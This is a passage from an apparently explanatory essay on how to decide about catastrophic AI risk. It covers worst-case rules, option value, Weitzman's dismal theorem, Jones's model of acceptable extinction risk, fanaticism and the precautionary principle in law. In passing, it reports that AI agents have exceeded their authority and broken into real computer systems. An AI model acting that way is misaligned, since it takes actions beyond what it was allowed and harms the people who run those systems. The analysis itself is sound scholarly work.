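Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the country abstains, because 0 is better than −6.58 or −40.50. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a less pessimistic rule, which gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst, but doesn't specify how much to give each. In this example, someone who puts less than about 53% of the weight on the favourable end of the range would abstain, someone who puts more than about 91% on it would choose fast integration, and anyone in between would choose staged integration.

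The last column of the table is for minimax regret, the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option at the same probability. Abstaining has a regret of 8.99 when $p$ is 0.1%. Staged integration has a regret of 3.24 when $p$ is 0.1%, where fast integration is better, and 6.58 when $p$ is 5%, where abstaining is better. Staged integration has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule favours it.

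That result is fragile. If the top of the range were 6% instead of 5%, the largest regret from staged integration would rise to 9.09 and abstaining would be best. Abstaining would also be best if fast integration were removed from the list, because its largest regret would then be the 5.75 missed from staged integration, which is less than staged integration's 6.58. It is hard to see why a country should give up staged integration because it lost an option it would have rejected anyway.

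A broader objection is that these rules ignore information. Suppose 99 of 100 equally good forecasters put $p$ at 0.1% and one puts it at 5%. Their average is about 0.15%, at which fast integration has the highest expected value. If the forecasters are evenly split between the two estimates, the average is about 2.6%, and abstaining has the highest expected value. Under the worst-case rule, the country abstains in both situations because only the highest estimate counts. Defenders could reply that an average of guesses is not a measured probability, and that a careful person would leave the lone forecaster out of the range. But leaving that forecaster out lowers the top of the range to 0.1% and makes fast integration best, so the choice depends on who sets the range.

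### When is it worth waiting?

So far the country has had to decide once and for all. If more evidence about $p$ is coming, the country may do better to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a similar problem with wild land. A government that delays a dam can still build it later, but if it floods the valley and then learns that people valued the land more than the electricity, it cannot restore the valley.

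The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. People don't have to dislike risk for this to matter. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that $p$ is 0.1% and a one in ten chance that it is 5%, and a year of research would reveal which. The average probability is then 0.59%. If the country decides today, staged integration is best, with an expected value of about 4.5. If it waits, it can choose fast integration after good news and abstain after bad news, so the expected value is

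$$0.9\times8.99+0.1\times0\approx8.1.$$

The country gains about 3.6 by waiting, even though acting today already looked worthwhile. It should wait unless the harm from delay, such as the deaths of patients before a new treatment arrives, exceeds 3.6.

In *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, the economists Urvashi Narain and Michael Hanemann, writing with Fisher, found that irreversibility favours caution in more situations than economists had generally recognized. But this case for caution depends on people learning about the risk while they wait. If they can learn how dangerous an AI system is only by using it, abstaining for a year teaches them little. They would learn more by integrating in stages, provided they could still turn back after the first stage. Delay can also be irreversible if it lets a less careful rival take the lead.

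### Can the expected loss be infinite?

The thresholds in the example also depend on counting a catastrophe as −1,000. If it counts as −10,000, fast integration is best only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.05%, and the country should abstain when it is above about 0.24%. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some dangers the expected loss has no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

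The argument begins with uncertainty about how widely the possible outcomes spread. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known average. If economists also know the standard deviation, the chance of a result at least six standard deviations below average is about one in a billion. But they have to estimate the standard deviation from past data, which contain few disasters. Averaging over all the values it might have turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution. With ten past observations and a common neutral starting assumption, the chance of a result at least six estimated standard deviations below average is about one in 15,000.

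Student's t-distribution has a fat tail, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. If $y$ is the logarithm of consumption, the probability density far out in the tail is proportional to $1/|y|^{\,n+k}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ measures the strength of prior knowledge. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

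The other ingredient is a standard formula for how much people value consumption $c$:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With $\gamma=2$ the formula becomes $-1/c$. If consumption falls from 1 to 1/2, people lose 1 unit of wellbeing, and if it falls to 1/1000, they lose 999. The loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

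To find the expected loss, we multiply each loss by its probability and add the results. Far out in the tail, each contribution is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{(\gamma-1)|y|}}{|y|^{\,n+k}}.$$

When $\gamma$ is above 1, the top of the fraction grows exponentially and the bottom grows only as a power of $|y|$, so the fraction eventually grows without limit and the total is infinite. Weitzman worked with a related quantity that also has no upper limit: how much people would give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption. He suggested that this might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary for catastrophes. People who maximize expected value using this formula for wellbeing already have reason to fear unknown odds more than known ones.

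However, the infinity comes from consumption levels far too low for anyone to survive. With $\gamma=2$ and $n+k=10$, the contributions shrink until consumption falls to about 1/22,000 of today's level, and only then grow.

Weitzman therefore sets a lower limit on consumption, below which people die. With $\gamma=2$, the share of their consumption people would pay to remove a probability $q$ of such a catastrophe is

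$$\frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the value people place on avoiding it, as a multiple of annual consumption. For an ordinary person's own life, $\lambda$ is about 100. At that value, people would give up a third of their consumption to remove a 0.5% risk. Weitzman thinks civilization might be worth much more, and with $\lambda=1{,}000$ they would give up 83%. Nobody knows how to measure the value of a civilization to within a factor of ten.

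### Nordhaus's objection and Weitzman's reply

Weitzman's main critic was William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates this with a simpler version in which the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to $c^k$, with $k$ now measuring how thin the tail is. The expected loss is finite as long as $\gamma$ is below $k+2$, so it is finite when $k=1.5$ and $\gamma=2.5$, but infinite when $k=1$ and $\gamma=3.5$. A fat tail therefore does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman's theorem is more sweeping because it applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption,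 which makes near-zero consumption more likely.

Nordhaus also objects to letting the loss grow without limit. Under Weitzman's original formula, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, even one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus examined two databases of past collapses in consumption and found that the tails of the distributions did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply. This evidence is useful for ordinary economic disasters, but no such database could include human extinction.

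His most practical point is that the theorem leaves out policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the danger from them should not affect how much people spend on asteroid defence. In the integration example, the choice depends on how much staged integration reduces the risk. If staging left $p$ unchanged, fast integration would be better for any $p$ below 1, however terrible the catastrophe.

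In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied to the first of these papers that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting losses or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they put the limit, and they have no good way to choose. The jump from a third of consumption to 83% shows how much this choice can matter. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell politicians when the answers differ.

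Nordhaus gives good reason not to spend everything just because the expected loss is infinite, but Weitzman shows that a finite figure can be just as arbitrary. The dismal theorem is therefore more useful for exposing false precision than for setting government policy.

They also disagreed about whether people could correct mistakes later. Weitzman doubted it for climate change, because about 70% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after ten years and about 35% after a century. With AI, mistakes would become harder to correct as humans and AI became more integrated.

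Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers whose worst cases might compare with catastrophic climate change. He thought climate change was more worrying than the others but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

### Taking a small risk again and again

A risk that seems tolerable once may be intolerable if people take it repeatedly. The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. If the chance of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is

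$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37.$$

If the annual risk of catastrophe stays constant, the chance of survival approaches zero over long periods. A lower annual risk only postpones this. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival still falls to about 37% after 1,000 years.

A gambler can face the same problem. Suppose he bets all his money on each toss of a coin, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten tosses, his expected wealth is about six times what he started with, but there is a 99.4% chance that he is broke. The average is high only because he has a 1-in-165 chance of winning every toss and ending up with 1,024 times his original stake.

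If the country chooses fast integration with each new generation of AI and $p$ is 0.4%, each choice has a positive expected value, but the chance of a catastrophe within 100 generations is about 33%. A catastrophe in the first generation would also cost the country the benefits of the next 99, worth up to 990, so the true loss could be nearly twice the −1,000 in the example. This is a good reason to evaluate the whole series of choices, which someone who maximizes expected value can do by counting everything that a catastrophe would prevent.

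The argument also assumes that the risk never falls. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. The risk from AI could fall like this if the danger is greatest while people are learning to build it safely. But if every new model brings a new danger, the risk may stay high. Abstaining from AI wouldn't remove the risk of ruin, because pandemics and nuclear war would remain possible, and AI might help prevent them.

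People who use precautionary reasoning about ruin can also disagree about what to fear. Taleb and his co-authors applied it to genetically modified crops. Weitzman thought a disaster from such crops much less likely than one from climate change, partly because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes.

### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. He published the working paper in a journal the following year.

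In its simplest version, AI raises consumption by $g=10\%$ a year but has an annual probability $\delta$ of killing everybody. It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

$$v(c)\le\frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about \$250,000 and average consumption is about \$40,000, so $v(c)$ is about 6. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption and they should accept less risk.

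If the annual risk is 2%, $g/\delta$ is 5 and people should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, they should continue until $v(c)$ reaches 10, and how long that takes depends on risk aversion. With $\gamma=1$, $v(c)$ rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one in three chance of extinction. With $\gamma=2$, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. Jones made up both annual risks, yet with $\gamma=1$, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommended time from 40 years to zero.

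Poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. With $\gamma=2$, $v(c)$ equals $7c-1$ when average American consumption is 1. For someone who consumes half the average, $v(c)$ is 2.5, so she should accept the 2% annual risk that the average American should refuse. A single global policy on AI would therefore impose a risk that some people have reason to want and others have reason to reject.

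In a second version, adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction instead of an annual one. People choose once between adopting AI and continuing with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI would be worthwhile.

| Benefit of AI | $\gamma=1.01$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
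| Consumption becomes infinite at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Consumption grows 10% a year and people live twice as long | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Consumption becomes infinite and people live twice as long | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to wellbeing. Jones scores death as 0 and a year of life as $7-1/c$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today's. A year of life therefore scores 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, a person should accept up to a one in seven chance of extinction to reach the maximum. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

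Longer lives change the result much more. A year of healthy life at 150 keeps its value even if the person already has plenty to consume. Jones assumes that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With $\gamma=2$ and 10% growth, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

In Jones's model, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only increases consumption, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. At $\gamma=2$, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a very large number of future people would enjoy the longer lives. The 91.2% figure is hard to take at face value, because it depends on weighting the future so heavily that a permanent reduction in death rates becomes almost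 infinitely valuable.

The model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same danger either way, but many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Counting that would lower the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk would also be lower if people could get longer lives more slowly, without taking the whole risk.

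At $\gamma=2$, the acceptable risk for fast growth alone is almost exactly the 5% median estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If that estimate is roughly right, people who disagree modestly about risk aversion or medicine could reach opposite conclusions.

Later studies have extended the model. In one version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the danger grows as people get richer. The expected time until extinction is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g}$, so growth four times as fast would halve that time. The main result about risk aversion still holds: if $\gamma$ is above 1, a planner should accept very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. The acceptable risk is much larger, and rises more with growth, if $\gamma$ is 1 or less.

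Another extension, the blog post *'The AI Dilemma'*, considers pausing AI. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error that had made the program miss the best length of pause. With the corrected code, some pause is best under certain assumptions, which agrees with Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping an option open.

Jones later wrote a paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk, which he lists in Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. His earlier figures give a rough idea of the scale. If a person's life is worth \$10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth \$100,000 to her, or two and a half years of average consumption. The average person could not pay that at once, so the figure is not a budget, but it suggests that even a 1% risk could justify a great deal of safety work if that work was likely to succeed.

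### Should tiny probabilities decide?

If the stakes are large enough, almost any probability can decide an expected-value calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with Pascal's mugging, a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger will keep his word, so the stranger promises more, until a trillionth of the reward is worth more than the wallet. If the man maximizes expected value, he should hand over the wallet.

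He can refuse if he thinks larger promises are less believable. For example, if a promise ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. He can also refuse if there is a limit to how good any reward could be for him, as in Jones's model when $\gamma$ is above 1. The dismal theorem also depends on whether probabilities fall faster than stakes rise.

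In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any modest benefit that is certain. Bradley Monton rejects it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He reasons that a person has only one life, so she has little reason to sacrifice it for the sake of an average that would emerge only over vastly many lives. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in ten thousand.

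A threshold like Buffon's creates a problem when people can divide a risk into parts. A catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening this century has about a one in 20,000 chance in any given year, which is below the threshold. A government that ignored the risk each year would ignore it for the whole century, although 0.5% is well above the threshold. Licklider's warning about many very unlikely events applies here too.

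Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that people who reject fanaticism have to accept something worse. For instance, they may have to let a tiny difference in probability decide between options with vastly different stakes. This seems a serious problem for a fixed probability threshold, because someone who uses one could spend a fortune to prevent a disaster just above it and nothing to prevent an equally terrible one just below it.

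Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) how hard it is to find a comfortable position on such trade-offs. Suppose a woman is certain to get one extra year of happy life. She can exchange it for a 99% chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. She can repeat the exchange as often as she likes, each time multiplying the reward by ten and reducing her chance by a hundredth of its current value. After 2,000 exchanges, her chance of getting any extra life is about one in 500 million.

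If she accepts every exchange, she gives up a guaranteed year for a tiny chance of a much larger reward. If she stops, she refuses ten times the reward to avoid slightly lowering her chance of getting it. She might instead say that each exchange was an improvement but that the last position is worse than the first. Then "better" no longer works as a ranking, and someone could lead her through a series of exchanges back to where she started, charging her for each one. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has at least one of these consequences. Strange answers in extreme cases are therefore not enough to discredit expected value, since its rivals give them too.

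Most of the probabilities in the dispute over AI are not that small. The lowest value in the invented example is one in a thousand, and even the expert panel's median for a catastrophe by 2030 under slow AI progress was about one in 1,250. Someone can reject fanaticism completely and still take a risk of that size seriously. A person who puts the chance at one in a trillion is in a different position, but as Ord and colleagues showed, she also has to be extraordinarily sure of the argument behind her estimate.

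The same problem can arise at ordinary probabilities when the stakes are large. If a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives, its value might be −1,000,000,000 instead of −1,000. Staged integration would then be worse than abstaining unless $p$ were below about one in 40 million, and the country's choice would depend almost entirely on a guess about how many people might live in the distant future. The case for caution is easier to defend if it holds with the smaller loss of 1,000.

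The probability that matters for a decision is how much the decision changes the risk, which can be far less than the risk itself. In the example, choosing staged over fast integration removes three quarters of the risk. One person who gives £10 to AI safety research removes almost none of it. If ten million such gifts reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each would reduce it by an average of one in a billion. But it would be odd if the ten million people had good reason to give as a group and none of them had any reason to give individually.

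## What does the precautionary principle require when probabilities are unknown?

Governments often have to decide how to respond to a danger before anyone can estimate its probability. For years they disregarded signs that asbestos damaged people's lungs because nobody had proved the connection, and proof often came too late to prevent severe harm. The precautionary principle emerged in international law in the 1980s partly in response to such cases. Its common summary, "better safe than sorry", doesn't help a government decide whether it is safer to restrict brain implants or to offer them to everybody.

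### Three wordings

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This doesn't oblige them to act, since they can still reject a measure because it is too expensive or wouldn't work.

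In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) publishes, calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity and requires that the people it might affect have a say. If governments applied this rule to AI companions, a company would have to show that its chatbot did not damage users' judgement, and critics would not have to show that it did.

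The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives officials a procedure. Scientists first evaluate the danger as completely as they can. If they find reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty, politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. They may decide to do nothing, or only to pay for research. Any measures must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and open to review as the evidence improves. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission does not aim for zero risk and accepts a total ban only where nothing less would be enough.

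The Commission is also more cautious than the Wingspread group about shifting the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's official EU summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, unless it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. Authorities may require a particular producer to prove that its product is safe, but they can't require this for all products.

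In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified a structure that all wordings of the precautionary principle share: if an activity might cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, people should apply a certain remedy.

| Wording | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures for lack of certainty |
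| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that exceed the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate, reviewable measures, or none |

Anyone who invokes precaution about AI has to specify the same three things: the possible harm, the evidence for it, and the response. One person might say that AI could cause extinction, that nobody can rule this out, and that companies should therefore stop training new models. Another might say that AI agents could disable a hospital's computers, that agents have already broken into real systems, and that every hospital should therefore be able to run without AI for a week. The hospital argument is much easier to defend because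 the evidence is better and the precaution is less demanding, but that precaution would also protect people from far less.

People disagree most about how much evidence to require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the philosopher David Resnik asks only that a threat be plausible. Scientific arguments must support it, for example through an analogy with known cases, but it can still be extremely unlikely. Others would give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics reply that people who keep discounting reassuring evidence will form a distorted picture of the world. One answer is to weigh evidence this way only when writing regulations, since a regulator can demand strong proof of safety without believing that the danger is any more likely.

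### Does the principle forbid everything?

Almost every measure against one danger creates another. If a medicines regulator insists on ten years of tests, it keeps some harmful drugs off the market, but some patients will die waiting for good ones. The strong version of the precautionary principle requires precaution against any plausible and serious threat, so the regulator would have to both demand the tests and avoid demanding them. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

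Critics often argue that the precautionary principle is either trivial or self-contradictory, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the "dilemma objection" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If the principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, they say, it is trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. They argue that any stronger version contradicts itself. The charge of triviality seems overstated, since governments did wait for proof about asbestos, but the charge of contradiction is more serious.

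Merging with AI is a good example, because its advocates also argue from precaution. Suppose a country is deciding whether to let healthy people link their brains to AI. If it does, a future government might use the links to remove even the wish to resist it. If it doesn't, people might fall so far behind AI that they can never regain control, as Musk fears. Both outcomes would be catastrophic and irreversible, so if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out a choice, the country must both forbid the links and permit them. Limiting the links to a few volunteers wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because some risk of each catastrophe would remain.

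The contradiction arises because the principle requires so little evidence. Nobody has yet used an implant to change a person's political opinions on demand, or shown that an implant helps a healthy person keep up with AI. If the country required such demonstrations before taking precautions, neither catastrophe would count, and the principle would give no guidance on merging. An intermediate standard might admit one catastrophe and exclude the other, but people could easily choose a standard because they liked its result.

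*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* also defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In those cases he favours a large margin of safety, achieved at the lowest cost. By 2020 he thought maximin a terrible rule for regulation in general, but possibly a sensible one when the worst case is grave and its probability unknown. He added that the choice becomes difficult if removing the danger would also remove a chance of enormous gains. Decisions about AI usually involve this trade-off.

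### When should the worst case decide?

Maximin can be far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst result is better by 1. If things go badly only one time in a hundred, this means giving up a 99% chance of gaining 8 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the situations in which maximin is reasonable, drawing on criteria from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

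1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AI catastrophe fits the condition that probabilities are unknown fairly well, because there are no past cases and experts' estimates differ enormously. The milder harms of integration don't fit it, because researchers can measure how much pupils learn or how many polyps doctors miss. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown odds from the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention whether or not the odds are known. Someone who is pessimistic only because the odds are unknown should rely less on maximin as the estimates improve.

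Fast integration also has unacceptable possible outcomes, including extinction. But the cautious option must also be acceptable and keep people safe. A country that abstains from AI could still suffer a catastrophe caused by AI built elsewhere. If everybody might die whatever the country does, all its options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives it no reason to abstain. Gardiner's condition would fit an agreement among all the countries able to build such systems much better than a decision by one of them.

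For a similar reason, maximin can rule out a precaution that might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. The worst outcome of treatment is losing the lake and harming the animals too, so under maximin people should leave the lake alone. Under minimax regret, which compares each option with the best that people could have done, they should treat it. By the same reasoning, a government following maximin would not pay for AI safety research that might not work, because the worst outcome would then be a catastrophe plus the wasted money. Few people who call for precaution about AI would accept that conclusion.

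Requiring outcomes to be realistic excludes wild stories but leaves much to dispute. Experiments have shown that AI can be more persuasive than experts, and AI agents have exceeded their authority on real computer systems, so there is evidence for at least some of the steps toward manipulation and loss of control. There is much less evidence for a permanent dictatorship maintained through brain implants. People who want to count that outcome, or the helplessness that Musk fears, need to say which steps they think researchers could already demonstrate.

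### Would people miss the benefits?

Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest for integration to meet. Insurance, his everyday example, meets it easily because a householder hardly misses the premium. A healthy and prosperous person might hardly miss faster economic growth either, but someone with a fatal disease would miss a cure, and a family without clean water would miss an end to poverty.

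About 60 million people die every year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would mean 60 million avoidable deaths. Nobody knows whether AI will prevent deaths on that scale, but nobody knows the probability of catastrophe either, and it would be inconsistent to take the unknown danger seriously and dismiss the unknown benefit. In Jones's model, longer lives raised the acceptable risk of extinction far more than even infinite consumption did. This suggests that the condition is plausible for people who already live well and would only become richer, but much less plausible if AI could keep them alive.

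On the economist Jonathan Aldred's different reading, people meet the condition if the bad outcome is so terrible that no gain could make up for it. Many people would say this about human extinction. But a mother whose child has leukaemia might say it about her child's death, and she would then face such an outcome whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. Aldred's reading helps the case for caution only if extinction belongs in a separate class from the deaths of individuals. That view is defensible because extinction would also prevent everything that later generations might have done, but it needs its own argument.

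The condition is easier to satisfy if the cautious option includes most of the benefits. Suppose a country lets scientists use AI to design drugs but does not let AI agents run its hospitals and power stations. Refusing the agents might mean giving up very little medical progress, or a great deal if the best treatments came from systems that could run whole laboratories without supervision. The dispute would therefore be partly about engineering, and evidence could help settle it.

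Steel's broader objection is that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. As he describes them, they require a precaution that involves little sacrifice and is certain to prevent the catastrophe. Several rules that usually conflict with maximin would recommend the same choice in such a case, so the case doesn't show which rule to follow when a precaution requires a large sacrifice or might not work. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and questions whether any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution. People drafting an AI policy could still use Gardiner's conditions as a list of what they must establish before relying on the worst case alone.

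### Can proportion break the deadlock?

Defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to answer Sunstein's objection in several ways. Some would require a minimum level of evidence, so that far-fetched dangers don't count. Steel replies that the contradiction returns as soon as the evidence for a precaution's side effects reaches that level. The philosopher Per Sandin would consider only the danger that matters in a given context. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to guard against infection need not consider whether the prescription helps to breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a serious, well-known side effect. Others argue that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. That does not help a regulator, because a regulation is itself an action and can do harm.

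Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, if it is defined more exactly than as avoiding excessive bans. He requires a precaution to be consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it, so the remedy must be judged by the same standards of harm and evidence as the danger. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would work as well at a lower cost.

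Suppose a government considers banning companies from selling healthy people any implant that lets someone else stimulate their brains remotely, while still letting doctors treat patients with brain stimulation. It fears that people could permanently lose the ability to judge their rulers for themselves. It requires evidence that researchers have demonstrated in people the basic physical effect on which the danger depends. Doctors already relieve chronic pain by stimulating the brain, so the danger meets this standard. It only just does so, because relieving pain is very far from changing a political opinion.

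To check for consistency, the government has to ask whether its own rule could cause an equally grave and permanent loss. Advocates of merging would say it could, because people without implants would lose control to AI. But no researcher has shown that stimulating a healthy person's brain helps them understand or direct an AI, so this danger doesn't meet the standard of evidence and the rule passes. The rule would fail if the government counted every imaginable danger.

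If the government's version of the principle covered every serious harm to health, it would count against a ban on all stimulating implants. Such a ban would seriously harm patients by taking away a treatment known to help them, and the evidence for that harm is much better than the evidence for a dictatorship run through implants.

The government can compare its rule with other consistent measures. It could forbid all implants for healthy people, including those that only read brain signals. This would burden users more without adding protection against unwanted stimulation, because a device that only reads cannot stimulate. It would give some protection against surveillance, but the government would have to justify that separately. A less burdensome measure would require every implant to have an off switch that the wearer controls. That might be enough against a careless company, but a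 dictatorship could order people to leave the device on. The narrower ban is therefore the efficient choice if the government mainly worries about dictatorship, though the off switch may be if it mainly worries about companies.

This procedure stops people from demanding strong evidence for the dangers they want to dismiss and weak evidence for those they fear, but it does not tell them which standard to choose. If the government required proof that an implant could change a person's political views, its rule would have no basis, and an advocate of merging could defend that stricter standard in good faith. The result should also change as evidence arrives. If a trial showed that stimulation made healthy people much better at catching an AI's mistakes, the rule might no longer be consistent.

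### Does international law already oblige states to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that countries already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They hold that precaution has become a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment. International human rights law also requires states to protect life, and courts have applied this duty to dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI development even without scientific agreement about the risk, because many experts take the possibility of extinction seriously.

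Some legal authority supports each step. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that a state's duty of care applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2019 that the right to life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage and climate change. In a later case about the Torres Strait Islands, the Committee considered dangers from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead, though it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life.

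There is also substantial legal authority against a duty of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of it. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. Another scholar, James Crawford, thinks it can be read as permitting precautionary rules rather than requiring them. The argument for a duty therefore depends on extending the law in a way that courts might not accept.

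The case that the principle permits restrictions is stronger. That permission could help a country that restricted a foreign AI product and faced a complaint that it was breaking its trade commitments. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that governments may rely in good faith on qualified and respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree. Experts who warn about AI could provide such an opinion.

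Druzin and colleagues also want developers to bear the burden of proof, and to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms. This would go well beyond existing law. They accept that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach. Taken literally, the proposal would also keep almost any new AI system off the market, since nobody fully understands the possible effects of the current ones.

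Even if states have a duty, it would leave them much freedom. They would have to assess the risks and set up a system of licensing and supervision, but Druzin and colleagues do not say what rules it should contain. A government could claim to have complied by requiring companies to file an annual safety report. The duty would apply to companies only through national laws. Because it rests on the right to life, it would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence without anybody dying.

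### Is the danger too speculative?

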